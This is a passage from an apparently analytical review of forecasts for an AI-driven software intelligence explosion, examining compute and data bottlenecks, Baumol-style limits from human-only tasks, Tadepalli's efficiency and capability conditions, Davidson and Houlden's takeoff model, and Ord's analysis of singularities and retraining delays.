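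Davidson also argues from history that near-frontier experiments are not essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it used to, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

The argument somewhat weakens the claim that only near-frontier experiments matter. But research staff also grew rapidly in those years, which could have offset a shortage of experiments unless σ is close to zero. The world total also doesn't show how many near-frontier experiments any one company could run. A leading company could have kept its own number steady, or even raised it, by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI did something similar more recently. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's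 spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. On those figures, OpenAI could run more experiments relative to the size of its flagship model than a year earlier.

### Better experiments and other ways round

Even with a fixed number of experiments, choosing them better would speed up progress. The possible improvements Davidson lists are better ideas for algorithms, better experimental designs, stopping unpromising runs early and optimising every layer of the software. After thinking these through and talking to AI researchers, he finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by less than tenfold on today's chips, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up by less than thirtyfold. If the maximum speed-up is thirtyfold or more, then with equal weights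 σ is at least about 0.83.

This is a reasonable way to check an elasticity, since a value that implies an absurd limit is probably wrong. But nobody has measured that limit, so the argument depends on whether ten- or thirtyfold seems low. Part of the support comes from the same eight-person survey about research talent that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for their takeoff forecast. The listed improvements also have limits. If half of all experiments now yield nothing useful, even perfect selection would only double the number of useful ones. Davidson's list gives good reason to expect a large speed-up at the start of automation, but weaker reason to expect research to keep accelerating.

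His criticism of using elasticities from other industries is stronger. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which limits the possible speed-up to about sixfold. Other economic estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, with limits from just under twofold to about a hundredfold. These studies typically observed the ratio of labour to capital change by around a factor of two. Applying them to an automated workforce means extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. Manufacturing also has no equivalent of AI researchers testing an idea on a small model first.

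Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, close to 1. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms cannot do much with a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent production methods that suit the new balance of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work like this in days or weeks. They might, but they would need experiments to find out which new methods work, and the available chips would limit how fast those experiments ran.

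Manufacturing data are a weak basis for estimating the elasticity in AI research, so 0.7 is a poor estimate, but the true value could be lower as well as higher. Extrapolating far beyond the data is a problem for any constant elasticity, including Whitfill and Wu's favourable 2.58 and the values in Davidson's range.

Davidson's last reply is that a company needs only one route to better AI that does not depend on large experiments. It could concentrate on tools, data or whatever else made the best use of plentiful labour. Companies would certainly do this, since they would put their automated researchers where they were most useful, and it would give the loop more time before a shortage of compute limited it. But as the easy gains in those areas ran out, further progress would again depend on improvements that need large experiments.

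Davidson considers a σ between 0.83 and 1 most likely. Forethought understates the difference between these values by presenting it as small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, a thousandfold rise in labour already brings a tenfold speed-up at one end of the range and a 32-fold speed-up at the other. Both would be dramatic, so the early part of a software intelligence explosion looks possible anywhere in his range. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. He allows that compute might start to limit progress much sooner or much later than he expects.

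### How much compute goes into experiments

Leading companies already use most of their development compute for work other than the final training runs of their released models. Epoch AI compiled OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports. OpenAI spent $3 billion on what it called training compute and an estimated $2 billion on research compute. Because it is unclear how OpenAI separated the two, Epoch combined them into $5 billion for research and development. The final training runs for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the other models released around that time cost about a tenth of that total.

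The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same comparison for two much smaller Chinese companies, using their stock market filings.

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
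| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never release. The figures measure spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of calculations than of spending, because failed jobs and waiting time leave chips idle more often during experiments than during a final training run. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because about 40 per cent of its estimated training cost is for a single video model whose size the company has not disclosed.

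OpenAI therefore spent about nine dollars on other development work for every dollar it spent on final runs. Whitfill and Wu had assumed one dollar on other development work for every three on final runs. A constant error in this ratio would not affect their estimates of σ, which depend only on changes over time, but the size of the error shows how little evidence they had for the ratio. If the true ratio shifted during the decade, their estimates could be badly wrong.

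Spending on this scale supports the basic premise of the objection, since companies probably wouldn't devote so much to exploration if their researchers could work out what to do by thought alone. It is weaker evidence about σ, because companies can value two inputs highly whether or not one can replace the other.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's total computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a fixed stock of chips would be an abrupt change. A company could reduce the effect by moving chips from serving customers to development. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between development and inference in 2025, so using all of it for development would roughly double the compute available for that work, but the company could do this only once.

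Automated researchers would compete with their own experiments for those chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. OpenAI did not give the share, which may have started very low. As the share rises, a company has to weigh each additional AI researcher against the experiments the same chips could run. If experiments took part of the inference compute, the automated workforce would be correspondingly smaller than the earlier estimate of 20 million.

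### Whether data could run out first

Models need data as well as compute, and a better algorithm may be of little use without new data. Chan and colleagues report that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. People can also write examples of expert work for models to imitate, but they may struggle to do so for an AI that is better at the work than they are.

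In mathematics and programming, developers have largely worked around this problem with reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers. The approach also suits AI research fairly well. It suits biology much less, because experiments on living cells are slow and expensive, and their results are often hard to interpret.

Researchers disagree about how much past software progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that data accounts for most of it, and another that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter less. They suspect that filtering text for the first stage of training gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about later-stage training data, which companies may find easier to expand.

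Making such data takes compute because a model has to generate many attempts for every one worth keeping. Denain and Wu count this work as part of development spending. A shortage of data therefore adds to the demand for the same chips when a computer can check the answers, but more chips would not be enough when the answers can come only from the physical world. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress could accelerate in improving algorithms and other work that computers can check, without accelerating as much in fields that depend on real-world data. In that case the research loop could keep running, but it would take longer to produce an AI far beyond human ability in every field.

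## Whether tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies to a loop in which AI systems do all the research. People may keep doing some of it for a long time. For example, AI may lack the judgement to choose research directions, or regulators may require a person to approve each large training run.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of which go on essential work that only people can do. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does the rest instantly, the project still takes ten days, so AI can speed it up at most tenfold.

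### The Baumol effect

William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. Economists call this the Baumol effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to automation and argue that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year until they do nearly everything. Workers still earn about two-thirds of national income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

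Aghion and his co-authors then treat research in the same way. If machines take over some research tasks and automation stops there, the stock of ideas ends up larger but its long-run growth rate stays the same. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which helps progress as much as a growing workforce would. In this model, growth explodes only if machines do every task or if plentiful work on some tasks can easily make up for a shortage on others.

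### Two conditions for acceleration

Benjamin Jones (2025), one of the three economists, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds all three factors into a model of AI research. Tadepalli objects that, in the standard growth equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one.

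Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency, ν, is how much work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The boundary differs from everyday usage: if a model writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the gain as efficiency, because the model could already do the task. Both depend on the general level of AI technology, A:

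1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = cA^η

The exponent μ sets how quickly the human-only share of tasks shrinks as the technology improves, η sets how quickly efficiency rises, and c is a constant. The number of human researchers, L, and the stock of inference chips, Z, stay fixed. The chips supply AI labour X = νZ, measured in human researchers. Total research effort, R, then has two upper limits:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

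The first limit is the whole workforce, human and artificial. The second is the most the company could achieve if it had unlimited AI labour but people still had to do the remaining tasks. σ measures how well extra work on some research tasks can make up for a shortage on others. It differs from the elasticity between researchers and experimental compute. The tenfold limit in the 100-day project corresponds to a σ of zero, and the limit rises steeply as σ increases.

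| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest possible gain if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | about 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | about 130,000-fold |

The technology improves according to the same kind of equation as before, so its growth rate is proportional to R^λ / A^β. As A rises, AI labour grows in line with A^η and the human ceiling in line with A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research effort ends up following whichever grows more slowly. For growth to keep accelerating, R^λ has to outpace A^β under both limits, which gives two conditions:

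r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. This is the usual r, applied to inference efficiency. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same doubling of research.

Fast progress in AI efficiency cannot make up for slow progress in capability, or vice versa. If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can do, but the research still depends on tasks that only people can do. The number of those tasks falls too slowly, so growth eventually slows, as Baumol's reasoning predicts. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, the company runs short of AI labour. Suppose it has 1,000 human researchers and chips that can do the work of another 9,000. Teaching the AI more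 tasks spreads those 9,000 over more of the research, but the total can never exceed 10,000, and a workforce of fixed size cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

In Tadepalli's model, humans always do some share of the tasks, yet progress can still accelerate without limit. Automation speeds up as the technology improves, whereas Aghion and his co-authors assumed that it proceeds at a constant pace. Remaining human tasks therefore don't in themselves prevent this acceleration, as long as they are automated quickly enough.

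### How close the data come

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. He puts the first at about 2.5-fold a year and the second at about 2.4-fold. In logarithms:

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

This lies within the range of earlier estimates of r, but most of those used training efficiency. Tadepalli's figure gives half its weight to the fall in the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. That estimate alone would give an r_E of about 1.36. The other half comes from three estimates of training efficiency, one of which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale and puts progress at 9 per cent a year. Counting experimental compute as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill did in their second estimate, would lower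 r_E to 0.8, so reasonable choices can put the result on either side of the threshold.

Capability returns appear to have a much wider margin, at 3.45. On this estimate, each doubling of cumulative research divides the share of tasks that only humans can do by 2.5 and raises the human ceiling about 11-fold. The estimate uses a σ of 0.61 from a model of automation across the whole economy, because nobody has estimated σ for AI research. In the worst case, where σ is zero, the other baseline figures would still give capability returns of about 1.35.

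Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| Condition | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns above 1 | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The efficiency estimate sits almost exactly on the threshold, so any wide range around it will put roughly half the draws on each side. The figure therefore mostly reflects how little is known about efficiency.

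Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. The two conditions never held together in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but they did in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

The model also leaves out major considerations. It does not include experimental compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments could stop the loop even if both conditions held. It could also understate the loop's strength, because it does not allow for full automation and represents superhuman research taste, which drives the last stage of the AI Futures Model, as just another gain in efficiency.

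### From time horizons to automated tasks

The weakest part of the calibration is the estimate of how fast AI is taking over research tasks. Nobody has published a full list of these tasks and recorded which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the share from time horizons. He assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a skilled person, and that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He also weights tasks by the hours they take, and assumes that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k) once T is large. Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining human work:

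1 − 2^(−k)

With his baseline k of 1.31, the fraction is 60 per cent. The capability returns follow from k, the growth rate of the horizon (1.93 a year in logarithms) and the share of that growth due to software and not to more training compute (0.458):

r_C = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The 0.39 in the denominator is 1 − σ.

The length of a task is a crude guide to whether AI can do it. Choosing between two research directions may take an experienced scientist a few minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, but that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that take people about as long. The tasks used to measure the time horizon also suit AI unusually well, since most are scored automatically, have a clear goal and need little outside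 context. METR, which built them, rates each on 16 features that make real work messy. The average task has 3.2, and none has more than eight.

Tadepalli fitted k to only 15 tasks, the ones in METR's collection that had taken people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, but research projects can last months, so the formula extends far beyond the data. When he included every task longer than one hour, k fell to 0.52, which means each doubling of the horizon would automate only 30 per cent of the remaining work. Real programming jobs from a study of open-source developers gave a k of 1.87, but the study's researchers had asked for jobs of two hours or less. Self-reported times for tasks in 44 occupations gave 1.34, close to the baseline, although few of those tasks resemble AI research. If k were 0.52 and σ were zero, the capability returns would be about 0.5, and human tasks would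 hold back the loop.

Chan and colleagues report from Anthropic's records that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The remaining share therefore fell by about a quarter in five months, from 99 to 74 per cent. Tadepalli's baseline, in which the horizon doubles every 131 days, implies a fall of about two-thirds over the same period. The comparison is imperfect, because a company may not yet give AI all the work it could do, and the formula applies only to longer tasks. Still, the gap suggests that the horizon may overstate the pace of automation in practice.

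The simulations vary k but always assume that whether AI can do a task depends only on the task's length. The 85 per cent figure for capability is therefore too confident. Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck depends on the same assumption, and would be weaker if AI remained unable to do some short but important tasks for years.

### Acceleration before full automation

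In a model of the wider economy, growth can also accelerate while people still do much of the work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software, hardware and other fields as a network in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in the others. Higher output also pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

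*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists, explains that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough to reach the threshold. Automating a task in hardware research would contribute about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished much less steeply.

The calculation behind the 13 per cent figure, however, sets the elasticity between tasks at exactly 1, where no ceiling exists, so it does not resolve the Baumol objection. With a lower elasticity, growth tapers off as the number of AI workers increases. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but find that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset them. This finding agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition, though Chan and colleagues consider it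 indirect evidence because no data show which tasks will stay hard to automate.

In another simulation, Davidson and colleagues combine full automation of software research with 5 per cent automation elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. This simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. Because it assumes that AI already does all software research and lets growing output pay for more chips, it provides little evidence about whether software alone could accelerate while people still did part of the research. The economists add that an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to explode.

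Jones and Tonetti (2026) give tasks that depend on people a larger role in their forecasts in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call these tasks "weak links" and use American economic data to estimate their importance. By their estimate, 87 per cent of the private sector's productivity growth after 1950 would have disappeared if businesses had kept improving their machines but automated no new tasks. This supports the view that better machines bring limited gains until they spread to more tasks. However, Jones and Tonetti identified the newly automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call heroic.

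Their projections depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. If it continues at its historical pace across the economy, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, output becomes infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases, but it becomes explosive only once machines take over the last tasks holding back output. These dates are a poor guide to an AI company, because building sites and hospitals involve many physical tasks that software research does not. Still, the projections show that partial automation can produce an acceleration lasting decades as well as one lasting months.

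### An acceleration confined to AI research

So far, the human-only tasks discussed have been steps in AI research. AI could also take over all of those steps and still lag in other fields, for instance because it lacked data about them. Cunningham and colleagues represent this by distinguishing narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so the loop can accelerate even if broad capability does not.

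Broad capability also accelerates only if algorithmic progress speeds up by more than its usefulness elsewhere declines. Suppose that each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, algorithms improve 15 per cent faster, but a given percentage gain in efficiency adds 19 per cent less to broad capability than before. Broad capability then grows about 7 per cent more slowly after each doubling (1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93), even though algorithmic progress is accelerating.

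The available measurements show no such loss of usefulness. An index that combines many AI benchmarks has risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues therefore guess that each proportional gain in efficiency will keep adding about as much capability as before. But benchmarks can only include tasks whose answers can be scored, so the index may miss the abilities most likely to lag. Even if those abilities lag at first, gains in easily checked work could later spread to them.

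### Temporary spurts

The Baumol effect can also operate among the algorithms themselves. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, training depends on two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, and AI can improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process uses 50 units of compute, for a total of 100. If AI halves the compute needed for the second process, the total falls to 75, which raises overall efficiency by 33 per cent. Three further halvings bring gains of 20, 11 and 6 per cent. Even if the second process needed no compute, the first would still need its 50 units, so overall efficiency could at most double. Progress would be fast at first and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the first process.

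Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, as when engineers make a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new network architectures, which take more resources to test. Under Tadepalli's conditions, this partly favours the loop, because the cost of running models determines the supply of AI labour and he finds that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. AI may therefore help most with the improvements the loop most depends on, at least until the easily checked ones run out.

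A spurt can be very large before it ends. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a forum post about the economy as a whole, argues that the task with the slowest productivity growth sets the pace in the long run, but that partial automation can bring a period of much faster growth first. In the example of the two algorithms, efficiency can at most double because AI cannot improve a process that accounts for half the compute. If that process accounted for 1 per cent, efficiency could rise almost a hundredfold before progress stalled.

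## How fast the acceleration could go and where it would stop

Once AI systems do all AI research, the course of progress depends on how much the pace jumps when they take over, whether it then keeps rising, and how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. The condition r > 1 determines only whether the pace keeps rising.

### The jump, the returns and the ceiling

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put all three into one model for Forethought, a research group, in August 2025. Their simulations begin when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are as able as the researcher and think 30 times as fast, multiplying research labour by 900. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. Counting gains in capability as well as efficiency, they estimate that software had recently been doubling every three months.

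Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of the initial jump. Five AI researchers thought that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by between 2 and 20 times, with an average of 5. Since only about half of past progress came from software, software would have to improve about 10 times as fast to produce that average. When the researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the software figure rose to 28. A standard growth equation gives 15, which is the product of a 2.8-fold gain from having 30 times as many researchers and a 5.5-fold gain from their thinking 30 times as fast. Faster thinking contributes more because, unlike adding researchers, it does not lead to duplicated work.

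Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a middle value of 8, below all of these figures, because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. METR estimates that by November 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI twice as fast as before, which suggests that part of the jump has already happened.

After the jump, the length of each doubling follows from the one before:

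next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. They put it between 0.15 and 0.6, with a middle value of 0.3. If p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last.

The basic growth equation has no upper limit, so Davidson and Houlden added one by letting r fall in a straight line:

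r_n = r₀ × (1 − n/N)

The starting value r₀ lies between 0.4 and 3.6, n counts the doublings since full automation, and N is the number of doublings between full automation and the limit. When n reaches N, r is zero and no amount of research improves the software further. Acceleration stops much earlier, when r drops below 1. With the middle value of 1.2 for r₀, this happens a sixth of the way to the limit, and with a value of 2.4 it happens a little over halfway. That r falls in a straight line from r₀ to zero is a guess. Returns could collapse sooner if large gains need huge experiments, or they could hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

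### How much room software has left

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far AI software is from its limit by comparing AI with the human brain. They guess that training the first AI able to automate research will take about 10²⁸ calculations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. If that AI matches a human expert while running on about as much compute as the brain, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's training. To allow for errors in both figures, they use a range of 100 to a million.

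Human learning is probably far from the limit too. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, if one arrives each second. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter, so by that standard the brain has much too little data for its size. Correcting this might make learning more efficient by a factor of 10 to 100,000. More relevant and better presented material might add a further factor of about 10 to 3,000. AI could also gain from using learning rules that living cells cannot carry out, and from having copies exchange internal states directly instead of talking.

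Multiplying the low guesses for all these gains gives 10⁴, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap. Training efficiency could therefore improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ after full automation. Effective training compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so they equate this improvement to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

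Past efficiency gains have been far smaller. The largest cited is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Brains are good evidence that gains of the first few powers of ten are possible, but the rest of the estimated range comes from multiplying guesses.

The range also covers all kinds of software, and deep learning may have a lower ceiling. Ord points out that even an optimal neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence the same compute could support. He also expects that missing training data could stop an intelligent system from learning certain skills. By contrast, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that the need for better data will slow the loop but not stop it.

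### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They measured the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate, which includes gains from both software and compute. Software had supplied about half of that progress, so matching three years of it with software alone requires about six years' worth of software progress.

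| Progress, at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

GPT-2 came out three years before the first ChatGPT, which came out three years before o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Six years of progress would raise effective compute a millionfold. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this might mean a thousand times as many copies, each running four times as fast and considerably more capable. They think a thirtyfold speed-up over a whole year is out of reach without a major paradigm change. By a rough calculation, their model gives about a 20 per cent chance of a takeoff faster than the median in AI 2027's takeoff forecast.

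With every input to the model at its middle value, nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump at automation, and the feedback loop adds little. The first doubling of software after automation takes about 11 days. The doubling time falls to just under 9 days after 15 doublings, then lengthens to about 17 days by the end of the year. Software doubles about 35 times over the year, equal to 4.4 years of overall progress. It would have doubled 32 times if the doubling time had stayed at 11 days.

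The 57 per cent figure has a similar explanation. Fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and the range assumed for the initial jump already implies a 60 per cent chance that it is sixfold or more. The evidence for that range comes mostly from very small surveys, so the headline result is no more reliable than those surveys.

The returns to research matter more for the extreme outcomes. The table shows the first-year progress the equations give when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their middle values.

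| Input | Range | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research at the start, r₀ | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1 to 11 years |
| Initial jump | 2 to 32 times | 1.1 to 6.7 years |
| Distance to the limit | 6 to 16 years of progress | 3.4 to 5.1 years |
| Effect of more researchers, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 to 4.5 years |

At the top of the range for r₀, software reaches its limit within the year. The distance to that limit matters a great deal when returns are high, because software cannot make ten years of progress in one year if the limit is only six years of progress away. In the central case the distance makes little difference, because progress slows long before software reaches the limit.

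In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one was almost unchanged, at 59 per cent, but the chance of fitting in ten years rose to 32 per cent. Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to their assumptions that, at the earlier starting point, returns are more favourable and the limit is further away.

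### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Without a ceiling, the standard equation has a stranger consequence. If growth accelerates at all, software quality becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* investigates when this really follows. He starts from the equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Ord's r is the exponent in this equation, not the returns to software research. In the notation of the feedback loop, the exponent is 1 + λ − β and the returns are λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but otherwise they can differ considerably. For example, Davidson and Houlden's middle values give returns of 1.2 and an exponent of 1.05.

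In Ord's equation, any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. Other equations behave differently, for example:

dA/dt = A log A

Here the growth rate rises without limit as A increases, so growth is faster than exponential. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), which is finite at every time t. Starting from 10, A is about 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. If dA/dt were A² instead, A would become infinite after a tenth of a unit from the same starting point.

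Ord finds the A log A form plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes slightly more in a larger community. He admits this is a narrow case, since any duplication of work or shortage of easy ideas could mean the form no longer holds.

Ord gets his more important result by treating improvement as a series of separate rounds. He calls the time each round takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at that date, however large the gains become.

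A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. As with the shrinking doublings of the time horizon, infinitely many rounds fit into 30 months if the first takes three months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the rounds instead take 3 months, 3/2 months, 3/3 months and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit and A never becomes infinite. When infinitely many rounds do fit into a finite time, even a fixed gain per round is enough to make A infinite.

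Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could come close to zero. He expects an intelligence explosion to have rising growth rates while AI shortens the generation time, then very fast exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

This rules out a singularity but still allows a fast takeoff. If rounds shortened to a minimum of one week and each doubled training efficiency, a year of weekly rounds would multiply efficiency by 4.5 × 10¹⁵, close to the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for the limit. Ord notes that running human-speed progress ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

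His analysis weakens forecasts that depend on the shape of the curve. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on what happens at every level of A, so no measurement over a limited period can settle the question. For example, growth of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months would be faster than exponential, but if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would still be finite at any future date.

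Some forecasts predict that AI will reach an infinite time horizon on a specific date. That would mean only that an AI had become perfectly reliable at the type of task in the test. It could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

### Waiting for the next model

In deep learning, the training run sets the most obvious minimum on the generation time. Chan and colleagues report that these runs can take three months or more. If each round needed a full three-month run and the runs did not overlap, only four rounds would fit into a year. Each round would then have to multiply effective compute by about 5.6 to raise it a thousandfold in that year. Existing models would keep doing research during each run, but they would be no more capable than when it began.

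A company can shorten its training runs as training efficiency improves. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given ability, the company can train an equally able model on the same chips in half the time, but it can't also use that gain to train a better model. Cutting a run from 90 days to one day would use up about six and a half doublings of efficiency. Davidson and Houlden put the limit at between 20 and 53 doublings, so this would still leave many for improving models unless the limit is close. The company must also spread the work across its chips well enough, since some training steps must wait for earlier ones.

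Another option is to keep the same underlying model and improve it repeatedly with further reinforcement learning, better prompts and better tools. These rounds of improvement can be much shorter. Ord thinks that an AI redesigning the software tools around itself could complete a round in seconds, but expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such methods can go.

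Cheaper inference avoids the wait for a new model, because the company can immediately use the savings to run more copies of its current model or run them faster. These copies are no more capable than before, so if progress depends on better judgement about which experiments to run, the company will eventually need a new model.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, estimates how much retraining would delay the acceleration. Davidson's rough central estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the length of its training runs. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 per cent longer. The effect is larger in more extreme scenarios. If one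 doubling would have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises the number to two.

Davidson also built a simple simulation in which software progress starts at about ten times its recent speed and has no ceiling. The table gives the number of months until software quality becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
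|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. The 20 per cent estimate is lower because it assumes that companies shorten their runs step by step as research speeds up, so runs are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast. In the simulation, automation arrives while runs are still long. So a company that automated its research suddenly would lose much more time to training than one that did so gradually.

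The simulation favors an explosion by assuming that the company can train one model continuously, adding to earlier training with ever better algorithms, so it never has to wait for a complete run to finish. Under Ord's results, a minimum length for each run would rule out the infinite endpoint. The simulation is therefore better evidence that retraining delays an explosion than of how long the explosion would last.

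In the August 2025 model, Davidson and Houlden added the same retraining penalty of one extra doubling. This barely changed the chance of fitting three years of progress into one, which was 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without it. Retraining softens a slowdown as well as an acceleration, because a company can return to longer training runs when research slows. The initial jump, which produces most of the speed in their central case, already allowed for training time.

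Long training runs are therefore unlikely to stop the loop, but they could easily stretch a takeoff from a few months to a year or more. Davidson concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months was unlikely unless training runs had already shortened to a month or less, or inference and post-training brought large gains by themselves.

### How many researchers can work at once

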